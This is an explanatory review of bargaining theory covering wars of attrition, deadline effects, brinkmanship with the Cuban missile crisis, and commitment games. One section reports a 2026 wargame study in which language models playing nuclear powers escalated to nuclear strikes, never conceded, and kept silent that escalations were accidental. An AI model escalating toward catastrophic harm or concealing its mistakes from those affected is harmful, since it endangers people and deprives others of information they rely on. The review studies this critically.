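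Expecting news can also make the parties wait. In their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) describe a model of talks before an election whose result will show which side is better able to resist. The two sides make incompatible demands and wait for the result. Some compromises would benefit both, but a side that proposes one makes waiting more attractive to its opponent, who can still hope for something better after the election.

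### Theories of the deadline effect

In Abreu and Gul's model, talks can go on for ever, but in the even contest half of them end within two periods. In experiments and real negotiations with a deadline, agreements tend to bunch in the last moments, which economists call the *deadline effect*. Several theories attribute it to different causes.

Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, attribute the waiting to the parties' imperfect control over when their offers arrive. In their model, every offer takes a random time to reach the other side. Suppose a message takes anywhere from zero to ten minutes. A party that receives an offer with two minutes left has at most a 20% chance of getting a reply through, so it should accept anything above 20 of the 100. With nine minutes left, a reply would probably arrive in time, so the party can hold out for much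 more. Each side would therefore like its offer to arrive late, but before the deadline.

In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, the parties make no offers early on, then make offers that the other side rejects, and finally either agree close to the deadline or miss it. Each side can expect close to half of the surplus, so both risk impasse without either gaining much over the other. This can happen even if neither side is obstinate or hides anything about its payoffs.

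Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment*, assume instead that a party that has rejected an offer can never later accept a worse one. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) credit them with first showing that this rule, combined with a deadline, can delay agreement.

A game with two rounds shows how. Ann and Ben are dividing 100. A coin toss decides who makes the offer in each round, and waiting for the second round reduces the value of a deal by a tenth. Suppose Ann makes the first offer and gives Ben *x*. If he refuses, he is bound to insist on at least *x* in the last round, so he gets *x* if Ann makes the last offer and the whole 100 if he makes it. Refusing is therefore worth 0.9(*x* + 100)/2 to him, which is more than *x* unless she offers about 82 and keeps only 18. If she offers nothing, he refuses but has no guaranteed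 minimum in the last round. Each then has an even chance of getting the whole 100, which is worth 45 today, so Ann offers nothing and they both wait.

In this example, the parties wait whenever waiting reduces the value of a deal by less than about 24%. Fershtman and Seidmann's general result also requires patient parties. It assumes that a party cannot later accept less than it has already refused. Any serious offer before the last round would therefore strengthen the party that refuses it, so nobody makes one. The assumption is realistic for a union leader who cannot go back to the members with less than they have already voted down, but less so for a shopper.

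*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) returned to obstinate types and added a deadline whose exact time nobody knows. A Brown University profile, *Jack Fanning*, traces the idea to the summer of 2011, when the US Congress argued for weeks over the limit on government borrowing and reached a deal just before the country would have defaulted. Standard models could not explain why rational politicians would let the talks run so close to the deadline.

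In the war of attrition, parties concede at a rate proportional to what they lose by waiting. With a deadline, the main loss from waiting is the risk of missing the deadline, which is negligible at first and very large at the end. Concessions are therefore rare in the middle of the talks and frequent near the deadline.

Fanning's *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines”* (2016) gives a version easy to work through. Everyone knows the deadline, but an agreed deal takes an uncertain time to complete, as when two sports clubs must finish the paperwork for a player's transfer before midnight. Suppose the clubs have ten days, waiting does no harm in itself, and the paperwork takes up to one day. Each club demands 60 of the 100 units of value the transfer would create and has a 5% chance of being obstinate.

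For nine days, neither club concedes, because a deal would still be certain to go through the next day. On the last day, a deal goes through with probability *u*, the fraction of the day remaining. Conceding is worth 40*u*, and receiving the other club's concession is worth 60*u*. Each club is indifferent between conceding and waiting if the other concedes at a rate of 2/*u* per day. This rate is 2 when the last day begins, 4 at noon and 8 with six hours left. Half of the agreements come within the first four hours of that day and almost all of them before seven in the evening. About a fifth of the transfers fail, nearly always because the clubs agreed too late to finish the paperwork.

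A flexible club can still expect 40, and the two clubs still lose about 20 between them, as Ann and Ben did in the talks without a deadline. In those talks, almost every pair of flexible parties eventually made a deal, and the loss came from delay. With a final end, delay causes no loss, but the clubs lose the same amount through deals that fail, so in this model a final end does not reduce the loss from stubbornness.

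If one club demands 70 and the other 60, the greedier one gives in on the first day with the same 53% probability as before. Deals then cluster at the start and at the end, with a lull in between. Fanning found the same pattern in his main model.

He also showed that as obstinate types become vanishingly rare, the shares approach Nash's solution however impatient the parties are, provided those types hold to fixed demands. Close to the deadline, the risk of ending with nothing matters more than the ordinary losses from delay, so the terms depend on how much each side would lose from failure, as in the game where each refusal might be the last. If obstinate types can instead change their demands over time, the shares approach those of a game of alternating offers with the same deadline. In either case little of the surplus is lost, so this explanation of wasteful last-minute bargaining also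 needs obstinacy to be more than a remote possibility.

### Ultimatums backed by proof

In many disputes, one side can end the talks by handing the matter to a court or an arbitrator. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, show that this power can hurt the side that has it, though one would expect it to help.

In their model, a party is justified if there is evidence that would convince a court, and unjustified otherwise. A justified party never gives in, but it needs time to gather its evidence and issues an ultimatum as soon as it has done so. An unjustified party can concede, wait, or bluff with an ultimatum. A party that receives an ultimatum must either yield or pay to go to court, where a party with evidence wins.

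Suppose Ann can issue ultimatums and Ben cannot. As before, each period in which she does not concede makes it more likely that her claim is sound. But if it were sound, she would probably have produced her evidence by now. If evidence reaches a justified party at a rate of 0.3 per period, 78% of justified parties have it within five periods. If Ben initially believes there is a 5% chance that Ann is justified, five periods without evidence would, taken alone, lower that to about 1%. Without the option of an ultimatum, holding out for five periods raised it from 5% to 14%. The option therefore slows the growth of her reputation. If evidence arrives quickly enough, she cannot build a reputation at all and agrees to Ben's terms at once.

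The option can also help Ann. If unjustified parties are likely to bluff sooner than justified ones can gather their evidence, her silence makes her claim more believable. Ekmekci and Zhang found that this happens only if Ben starts with a middling belief in her claim, and under some conditions it never happens. When justified parties are very rare, the option never helps. If there is also a wide range of possible demands, Ann's share is calculated as it would be without ultimatums, but the rate at which evidence arrives replaces her rate of impatience if it is higher. If both parties' rates of impatience are 0.1 and evidence arrives at a rate of 0.3, she gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 of the 100, compared with 50 without the option.

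Agreement is quick in that case, but if both sides can issue ultimatums and evidence arrives fast for each, there are equilibria in which neither ever builds a reputation and the talks can continue indefinitely. These delays persist even when justified parties are very rare. Ekmekci and Zhang infer that easier access to the courts may make disputes harder to settle.

The model predicts that unjustified parties bluff increasingly often until the other side's reputation passes a certain level, and then stop, so the rate at which disputes end should drop suddenly. Ekmekci and Zhang report this pattern in salary arbitration cases from Major League Baseball and the National Hockey League, which is some evidence for the model. More than 95% of the hockey cases settle before the hearing, so the two sides usually bargain under a threat of arbitration that neither carries out.

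Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the option to set a deadline for the talks makes the deal efficient and shifts power towards the party that has it. The results seem to differ because Ozyurt's negotiators gain credibility by imitating obstinate people who must carry out their threats, whereas Ekmekci and Zhang's must wait for proof, and the other side notices when it does not come.

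### Why anyone would be obstinate

The war of attrition and the theories built on it assume that some people would rather get nothing than accept less than a fixed demand. The obvious objection is that they assume this stubbornness without explaining it. Fanning and Wolitzky themselves list its origin among the field's open questions.

Abreu and Gul reply that any theory that picks one division from all the possible ones must rest on some small detail. In Rubinstein's theory, slight impatience between offers determines the division. They consider a slight chance of irrationality at least as plausible a starting point, especially because the talks can magnify it. In the example where both sides demand 60, that chance grows from 5% to 37% by the tenth period. This is a reasonable defence of starting from a small probability, but it does not explain why obstinate people should behave so simply.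 Abreu and Gul note that their result may fail if some people demand 60 but would quietly accept 48.

Fanning and Wolitzky survey other economists' attempts to derive obstinacy from ordinary motives. Deepal Basak assumed that each party has a private minimum, below which it would prefer no deal. A politician, for example, might lose office by accepting less. Those with a high minimum insist on it and the others imitate them, which produces the same war of attrition without any irrationality. Abreu and Rajiv Sethi showed with an evolutionary model that if flexible bargaining takes more thought, and the extra thought is a disadvantage, obstinate people never die out. Every type that demands some share must then coexist with one that demands the remainder. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that for any obstinate behaviour, some combination of payoffs and information makes it a person's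 only reasonable strategy. Their result is so general that it gives no reason to expect one kind of obstinacy over another.

Some accounts explain why bargainers are obstinate but predict agreement without delay. Shinsuke Kambe assumed that everyone starts out flexible and may become attached to a demand only after making it. The parties then choose exactly compatible demands and agree immediately, even if attachment is likely. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, derives the power to commit from what bargainers lose by backing down, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. A theory of delay therefore needs people who were already stubborn before the talks, or some other obstacle to a compromise.

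Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel raised another objection, based on outside options. Suppose that Ann and Ben could each get 45 by leaving the talks. If Ann became convinced that Ben would never accept less than 60, she would leave, because 45 is better than the 40 he would allow her. Ben would then get only 45 by pretending to be obstinate, when he could get about 50 by bargaining openly. The same holds for Ann, so neither pretends and they agree at once. Fanning and Wolitzky answer that the objection matters most when all obstinate people are greedy. If some make moderate demands, a flexible party can imitate them without driving the other side away.

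In experiments, as Fanning and Wolitzky acknowledge, small concessions do not immediately end the talks. This contradicts one prediction of the basic model, that a party which lowers its demand even slightly reveals that it is flexible and must immediately give in.

Sandholm and Vulkan, Ma and Manove, and Fershtman and Seidmann all explain waiting without relying on obstinate types. Wittbrodt's *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2026), a revised version of the model of imperfect memory described earlier, adds another such explanation. The responding party could be forgetful, but it could also be a committee whose mandate lists the deals it may accept, regardless of how much time is left. Such a committee can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum because it would treat the same offer the same way on any other day.

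Suppose only two deals are possible, one that gives the proposer 60 and the committee 40, and another that reverses the shares. In the equilibrium with delay, the proposer keeps asking for 60 and considers giving way only in the last period. The committee accepts 40 each time with a probability of 40/60, or two thirds, so in the last period the proposer expects the same payoff from insisting on 60 as from settling for 40. With two periods and no cost of delay, about 5% of talks fail, and the failure rate rises with the committee's patience. The effect weakens if the parties can adjust the division with side payments. Impatient parties then agree at once if their strategies don't depend on what happened earlier in the talks. Delay can return when the parties are patient and their strategies can depend on that history.

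## Brinkmanship as bargaining by raising the risk of disaster

In a war of attrition, each side loses a little by waiting. In some disputes, waiting also risks sudden ruin for everyone, as when a long strike might bankrupt the employer or a border standoff might turn into war. *Brinkmanship* means pressuring the other side by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

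Suppose one country wants another to give up a disputed territory. The target would lose 10 by conceding, and each side would lose 100 in a war. A threat to start the war is hard to believe, because the threatener would lose 100 and gain nothing by carrying it out. Schelling (1980) proposed threatening a risk of war instead, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960) called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance".

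He later illustrated the idea with two quarrelling climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, an example retold in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. Neither climber can convincingly threaten to jump, since both would fall. But either can move closer to the edge, where the footing is poor, which gives the other a reason to give way before somebody slips.

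Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, call brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The threatener arranges in advance that defiance may lead to disaster and gives up the power to decide whether it does, but must still control how likely the disaster is.

In the example, any risk above 10% is enough to move the target. At 12%, refusing costs it 12 on average, compared with 10 for conceding. If compliance is worth 10 to the threatener and the target refuses with probability *q*, the threat is worth

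10(1 − *q*) − 12*q*

to its maker. This is positive as long as *q* is below about 45%. A threat of certain disaster would cost 100 after a refusal instead of 12, so it pays only if the chance of refusal is below about 9%. The smaller threat is therefore usable against a much less predictable opponent.

Threatening only a risk of disaster is also safer if the threatener might carry out the threat by mistake. If that happens 5% of the time when the target has complied, the threat of certain disaster reduces the threatener's gain of 10 by 5 on average, while the threat of a 12% chance of disaster reduces it by only 0.6.

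The target must also believe that the danger will end if it gives in. If a 3% risk of war remained after it conceded, its total expected loss would be 13, and it would do better to refuse. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the side making the threat must be able to remove the risk quickly.

### Choosing the size of the risk

So far the chance of refusal has been fixed, but it should fall as the risk rises. Suppose one target in five never gives in. For the rest, the loss from conceding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and only the target knows the figure.

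| Risk of disaster after a refusal | Chance of refusal | Overall chance of disaster | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4% | −2 |
| 10% | 60% | 6% | −2 |
| 15% | 40% | 6% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 4 |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | −12 |

The threat benefits the threatener on average only if the risk of disaster is between 15% and 40%, and the best risk is 20%. Below 15%, the threat is worse than no threat, because most targets defy it and the threatener risks disaster for very little. Raising the risk above 20% only makes refusals more dangerous, since every target who could be frightened into giving in has already done so. A threatener that misjudged its opponent could easily choose a risk that leaves it worse off on average than if it had made no threat.

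### Making the small threat credible

Running a 12% risk of war is less harmful to the threatener than starting one, but it still carries an expected loss of 12. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by running that risk and so has no reason to follow through. One remedy is to set the risk in motion beforehand, so that it continues unless the target gives in. Repeated dealings can also give the threatener a reason to carry out the threat.

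Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, model an aggressor that demands a continuous stream of payments from a victim, though war would hurt both. If the aggressor can only start a war or keep the peace, it gets nothing. But if it can take a visible step that leads to war with a small probability, it can extract almost everything the victim would lose in a war.

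Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, the future payments are worth 80, and the aggressor's step carries a 5% risk of war. If the victim stops paying and the aggressor takes the step, the aggressor loses 5 on average from the risk of war but gains 76 on average from the 95% chance that payments resume. If the aggressor does nothing, the victim infers that it will never act and stops paying for good, so the aggressor is better off taking the step. By refusing, the victim would save only a moment's payment and run a 5% risk of losing 100 instead of 80, so the victim pays.

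Schwarz and Sonin illustrate brinkmanship with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He threatened to publish them unless the French court gave him money and permission to stay in England. The court dismissed the threat because publishing the letters would have made him a traitor in France and despised in Britain. He then printed a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints, any of which might have led the British to the rest, and the court granted him an allowance.

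The model shows only that such threats can work. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the victim never pays, and others in which the aggressor occasionally takes the dangerous step even though both sides have behaved as expected. The outcome depends on what the two sides expect of each other, which the theory does not determine.

### When both sides wait at the brink

In many crises, both sides make demands and risk disaster. Suppose Ann and Ben each demand 60 of the 100, and a disaster would leave them with nothing. They do not mind waiting in itself, but disaster strikes at a rate of 1% a day.

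This risk replaces the loss from delay in the ordinary war of attrition, and the same calculation shows that each party concedes at a rate of 2% a day. On any day there is about a 4% chance that one of them concedes and a 1% chance of disaster, so disaster comes before a concession one time in five.

If the risk is ten times as high, they also concede ten times as fast. The crisis lasts two days on average instead of twenty, and the chance of disaster is still 20%. It is the same if the risk starts low and climbs, because the rate of concession climbs with it. More generally, if each party demands a share *a*, the probability of disaster is

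2*a* − 1

which is the amount by which the two demands exceed what there is to divide. Demands of 55 each lead to disaster 10% of the time, and demands of 70 each lead to it 40% of the time. A few obstinate types make almost no difference: if each party has a 5% chance of being one, the figure for demands of 60 is still 20%.

Disaster is less likely when it would do more harm. If each party loses *D* on top of the lost deal, the probability of disaster when both demand 60 becomes 10/(50 + *D*), which is 10% if *D* is 50 and 1% if *D* is 950. Ann and Ben still lose 20 between them on average, the same as they lost to delay in talks without a deadline, because the lower probability exactly offsets the greater harm.

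This calculation assumes that a crisis is already under way, but the prospect of a more frightening disaster may also encourage people to start a crisis. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found that the probability of conflict can rise or fall as conflict becomes more damaging. A challenger may be bolder if it expects the other side to concede to avoid a terrible war.

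The 20% figure also holds only if both parties know the risk. If they think the risk is half its true level, they concede half as fast and the chance of disaster rises to 33%. If they think it is a tenth, the chance rises to 71%.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

The standard example of brinkmanship is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. The blockade was unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, but it brought armed forces into contact in ways neither government could control.

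Dixit and colleagues recount several near misses. A Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American spy plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. The captain of a Soviet submarine mistook flares from American aircraft for an attack and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. In one account, a signalman with a searchlight got stuck in the hatchway and kept another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, from going below. Arkhipov saw the Americans signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

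People close to the crisis disagreed about the danger. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Kennedy put it at 20% on the day the blockade began, and others say he later put it between a third and a half. Ellsberg eventually concluded that the higher estimates were right, because junior staff had not known how much control the leaders were losing.

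Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as a war of attrition with one step for each of the thirteen days. A side gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by conceding alone. In a disaster, each side loses between 0 and 10, and each knows only its own figure. A side that would lose less than 1 in a disaster never concedes, and this is true of a tenth of all possible opponents. The daily risk of disaster starts at 1%, passes 20% in the middle of the crisis, and reaches 100% on the last day, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect.

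The sides that would lose most from war concede first, so those that remain are increasingly tough. Suppose only sides that would lose less than 2 from war are left on the last day. A side that would lose 1.41 expects to lose about 0.71 whether it concedes or defies, because there is a 29% chance that the other will concede. Any side that would lose more than 1.41 concedes. There is a 50% chance that neither side concedes and war follows.

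In the model, the chance of disaster over the whole crisis is nearly 60%. Dixit and colleagues stress that their inputs are informed guesses, although doubling or halving the highest possible cost of war did not change the results much. The figure is probably too high because the model doesn't let a crisis end in a bargain that benefits both sides, as the real one did. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

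The crisis is also weak evidence for the power of a final deadline. As Slantchev points out in his lecture notes *Credible Commitments* (2014), a threat meant to prevent an action can stand indefinitely, but one meant to force an action gives the other side a reason to stall unless the threat has a time limit. Kennedy's first speech set no time limit, and his advisers soon worried that the Soviets would stall. His last private letter demanded an answer within 12 to 24 hours. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted, but he seems to have decided to back down before the letter reached him.

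Evidence from other crises is less favorable to brinkmanship. According to the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, Dan Reiter examined the historical record in a book and found essentially no case where brinkmanship succeeded in coercing an opponent. This is a serious objection to the tactic but a less serious one to the models, which predict that brinkmanship will often fail and will leave both sides worse off on average.

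### Whether the more determined side wins

People often describe brinkmanship as a contest of nerves, in which the side more willing to risk war prevails. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, place Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) and Robert Powell's early models in this tradition. They ask what all such games have in common, regardless of the order of moves or how much the players bluff.

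In one example, a challenger tries to take something worth 100 from a defender. A cautious response carries a 5% risk of war and otherwise saves 40 of the 100, while a bold response carries a 20% risk and otherwise saves 75. A defender who would lose 200 in a war does better with the cautious response, which is worth 28 on average, compared with 20 for the bold one. A more resolved defender, who would lose only 100 in a war, chooses the bold response, which is worth 40 on average, compared with 33 for the cautious one.

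This holds generally, because each kind of defender could always imitate the other. Let *C* be what war costs the less resolved defender and *c* the smaller amount that it costs the more resolved one. Suppose they choose moves with risks *r*₁ and *r*₂, which bring them *v*₁ and *v*₂ on average before counting the cost of war. Since neither wants to copy the other,

*v*₁ − *r*₁*C* ≥ *v*₂ − *r*₂*C*

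*v*₂ − *r*₂*c* ≥ *v*₁ − *r*₁*c*

Adding the two lines gives (*r*₂ − *r*₁)(*C* − *c*) ≥ 0, so the more resolved defender takes at least as much risk as the less resolved one. It also does at least as well, because it could make the same move and would suffer less if war came.

Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) seems to contradict this. In that model, a state may be less likely to prevail the greater its resolve, and may even do worse on average. The two results can both be true because Kenkel and Schram compare levels of resolve that the opponent cannot observe, so the opponent behaves the same way towards all of them. If the opponent can see that a state has become more resolved, the opponent's behaviour changes too, possibly to the state's disadvantage. Powell also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable, so better information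 does not necessarily make brinkmanship safer.

Kenkel and Schram's own result can fail if the risky move also places a direct burden on the state that depends on its resolve. Their example is Western arms for Ukraine, which carry some risk of a wider war but are mainly meant to affect the fighting. With different numbers in their model, the less resolved defender takes the 20% risk and the more resolved one takes the 5% risk, because a small effort is much less of a burden for the more resolved defender. In a later model, Powell let the challenger choose how much military force to use, with more force also bringing more risk. The more likely the defender is to be more resolved than the challenger, the less force the challenger uses.

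### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory won.

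On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. All-out conventional war scored 100, and the first use of a nuclear weapon scored 450. The models received descriptions of the options but not the scores.

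| | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The win rates exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 changed most. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, to 900, close to the top of the scale. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over minerals that it was losing, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

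The other two models behaved much the same with or without a deadline, so the deadline seems to have made one of the three far more aggressive and none noticeably more conciliatory.

Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear moves. They reduced their own level of escalation after 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and displays as well as attacks. After the use of nuclear weapons, they did so 18% of the time, though a separate count in Payne's appendix lists only 4 cases out of 28 (14%). Opponents retreated at a similar rate after explicit conditional threats, in 77 of 285 cases (27%). Determining whether nuclear moves had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents stepped down after ordinary moves.

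Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 is restrained because it was trained on human ratings, which favor peaceable answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override that restraint. This is plausible, but Payne acknowledges that no one outside the company can confirm it.

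It is unclear how much the deadline itself mattered, because Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without one. The open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers. In two of the four deadline scenarios, Payne told the models that their country faced destruction, and in one of these added that "all options must be considered". That wording might push a model towards nuclear weapons however much time was left. GPT-5.2 also escalated in the contest over minerals, where its survival was not at stake. This is some evidence that the deadline mattered, but that contest gave everything to the winner, which could also explain the escalation. Payne mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in one of the survival scenarios when nobody enforced the deadline. That is the relevant comparison, but the nine open-ended games do not include that scenario.

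The number of games is also small. If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 would still occur about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents in the two conditions. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player without a deadline, while five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini.

A larger problem for studying bargaining is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. The most serious threats counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Every gain for one side was a loss for the other, so no compromise could have benefited both. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Schelling's climbers hold back because a fall would kill them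 both, but Payne's players mostly lacked that reason. This makes it less surprising that none of them conceded, although they could not see the scores and might have been expected to avoid nuclear war anyway.

The accidents in the simulation also differed from those in the theory. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that took the action learned that the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, after it had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. An accident could help the side that had it, because the more extreme action gained ground. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, and opponents generally took accidents for aggression. That silence would be dangerous in a real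 crisis, because the other side can't make allowances for a mistake it doesn't know about.

Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, including the Claude model, which dated from May 2025. But the tendency to escalate isn't unique to those three. Payne cites two 2024 wargame studies of older models, in which Rivera and colleagues found that several tended to escalate, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts. The models in the second study were also very sensitive to how the scenario was worded, which makes it more plausible that wording explains part of GPT-5.2's change.

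## Committing first, and what happens when both sides commit

A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions, much as a party in brinkmanship gains by giving up some of its control over whether disaster happens. A *commitment* is a step that removes or penalises a party's own later choices so that others will expect it to hold its position. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because an opponent who sees that a party cannot give way must either give way or lose the deal. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, then kept seeing it at work during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

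### Ways to give up the freedom to concede

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. If the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and once he shows the seller the bet, she can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

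Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third person refuses, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000, in which case the bet pays nothing. A commitment made by contract therefore works only if the other side cannot easily bring the holder of the contract into the talks. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much.

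Public pledges are a more common method. Union leaders who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, may persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. The company then knows that the leaders would lose their positions if they gave way. Both the original demand and the final terms must be public for this to work, so an opponent that has no public to make pledges to may insist on secret talks. The demand should also be a round number or follow from a principle, such as matching the cost of living, because few people would believe that a union would strike for $2.07 but never for $2.02.

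A party can also send a delegate with fixed instructions. A company's agent may have authority to pay no more than $16,000, from a board that cannot meet again for months. A government may negotiate under a law that its legislature has no time to change. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 test by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, in which sending a delegate in ultimatum games helped whichever side sent one, provided the other side could see what the delegate stood to gain.

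Finally, a party can make itself unreachable, so that news of the other side's commitment cannot deter it from making its own. But the other side must know this, or it may commit itself too.

Schelling also describes how to loosen an opponent's commitment. If a union has pledged to accept no less than $2 an hour, the employer might offer benefits that nobody can convert exactly into an hourly wage. The union's leaders can then accept less without visibly breaking their word.

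### When both sides try

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. Whoever says them first gets the better deal. But if the two parties bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then they can no longer make a deal. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford formally modeled this danger.

In a simplified version, Ann and Ben are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to try to commit to a demand of 70. An attempt holds with probability *q*, because a pledge may not impress the public enough to bind the person who made it. If only one attempt holds, the other party settles for 30. If both hold, the talks reach an impasse. If neither holds, they split the 100 equally.

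Suppose Ben tries. If Ann does not, she gets 30 when his attempt holds and 50 when it fails, which is worth

50 − 20*q*

on average. If she tries as well, she gets 70 with probability *q*(1 − *q*), 30 with the same probability, 50 with probability (1 − *q*)² and otherwise nothing. This is worth

50 − 50*q*²

so she does better by trying whenever *q* is below 0.4. If Ben does not try, an attempt raises her expected payoff from 50 to 50 + 20*q*. Below 0.4, then, both parties always try, whatever they expect of each other, and the talks fail with probability *q*². At *q* = 0.3 that is 9% of the time, and each party gets 45.5 on average. Both would be better off if neither could make the attempt.

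When *q* is above 0.4, the game becomes chicken. Either only one party tries to commit and the talks never fail, or both randomise, each trying with probability 0.4/*q*. The lower half of the table gives the figures for when both randomise.

| Chance that an attempt holds | How often each party tries | Chance of impasse | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always | 1% | 49.5 |
| 30% | Always | 9% | 45.5 |
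| 40% | Always | 16% | 42 |
| 60% | 67% | 16% | 42 |
| 80% | 50% | 16% | 42 |
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 42 |

More reliable commitments do not raise the risk of failure above 16%, because the parties attempt them less often. But this ceiling exists only because the example limits demands to 70. If the parties can demand anything, and a larger demand is just as likely to hold, each will demand the whole 100. A party that doesn't try while the other does gets 50(1 − *q*) on average, less than the 50(1 − *q*²) it would get by trying. So both try, however reliable commitments are, as long as they are not certain to hold. At *q* = 0.8 the talks fail 64% of the time, and each party gets 18 on average.

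Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen proved a general result of this kind in 2008. In an earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), they considered commitments that always hold but cost a little to make. The parties can't settle on compatible commitments, such as 60 and 40, because if Ann commits to 60, Ben can get his 40 without paying for a commitment, and if he makes none, Ann would rather demand 100. In equilibrium, either one party takes everything or both randomise. If a commitment costs 1 in Ann and Ben's case, and both randomise, each demands the whole 100 with a probability of 98%, the talks fail 96% of the time, and each party expects to gain only 1. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only alternative to costly conflict is for one side to have authority over the other.

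### What makes a commitment hold

These bleak figures depend on the assumption that luck decides whether a commitment succeeds. In Crawford's model, a party holds its position because it would lose too much by backing down. Each party learns the size of its own loss only after making its demand, and does not learn the size of the other's. In the simplest case, the loss is either zero or greater than any deal could be worth.

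In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) reworked this case with *q* as the probability of the high cost, and found that there is always an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability *q*². When *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. At *q* = 0.3, in one equilibrium Ann and Ben each demand 65. If Ben's cost is zero, conceding brings him 35 when Ann cannot back down and 50 when she also concedes, or 45.5 on average. Holding out brings him 65 when she concedes and nothing otherwise, which also averages 45.5. If Ann had demanded 75, he would have held out, and her expected payoff would have fallen from 45.5 to 24.5. The risk that the other side will hold out keeps demands well below 100, but the talks still fail 9% of the time.

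Dutta then let the cost of backing down take any value within a range, and assumed that both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. These assumptions suit many political disputes. When the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible public demands over an anti-corruption law, nobody knew which side the public would favour. Huge rallies soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

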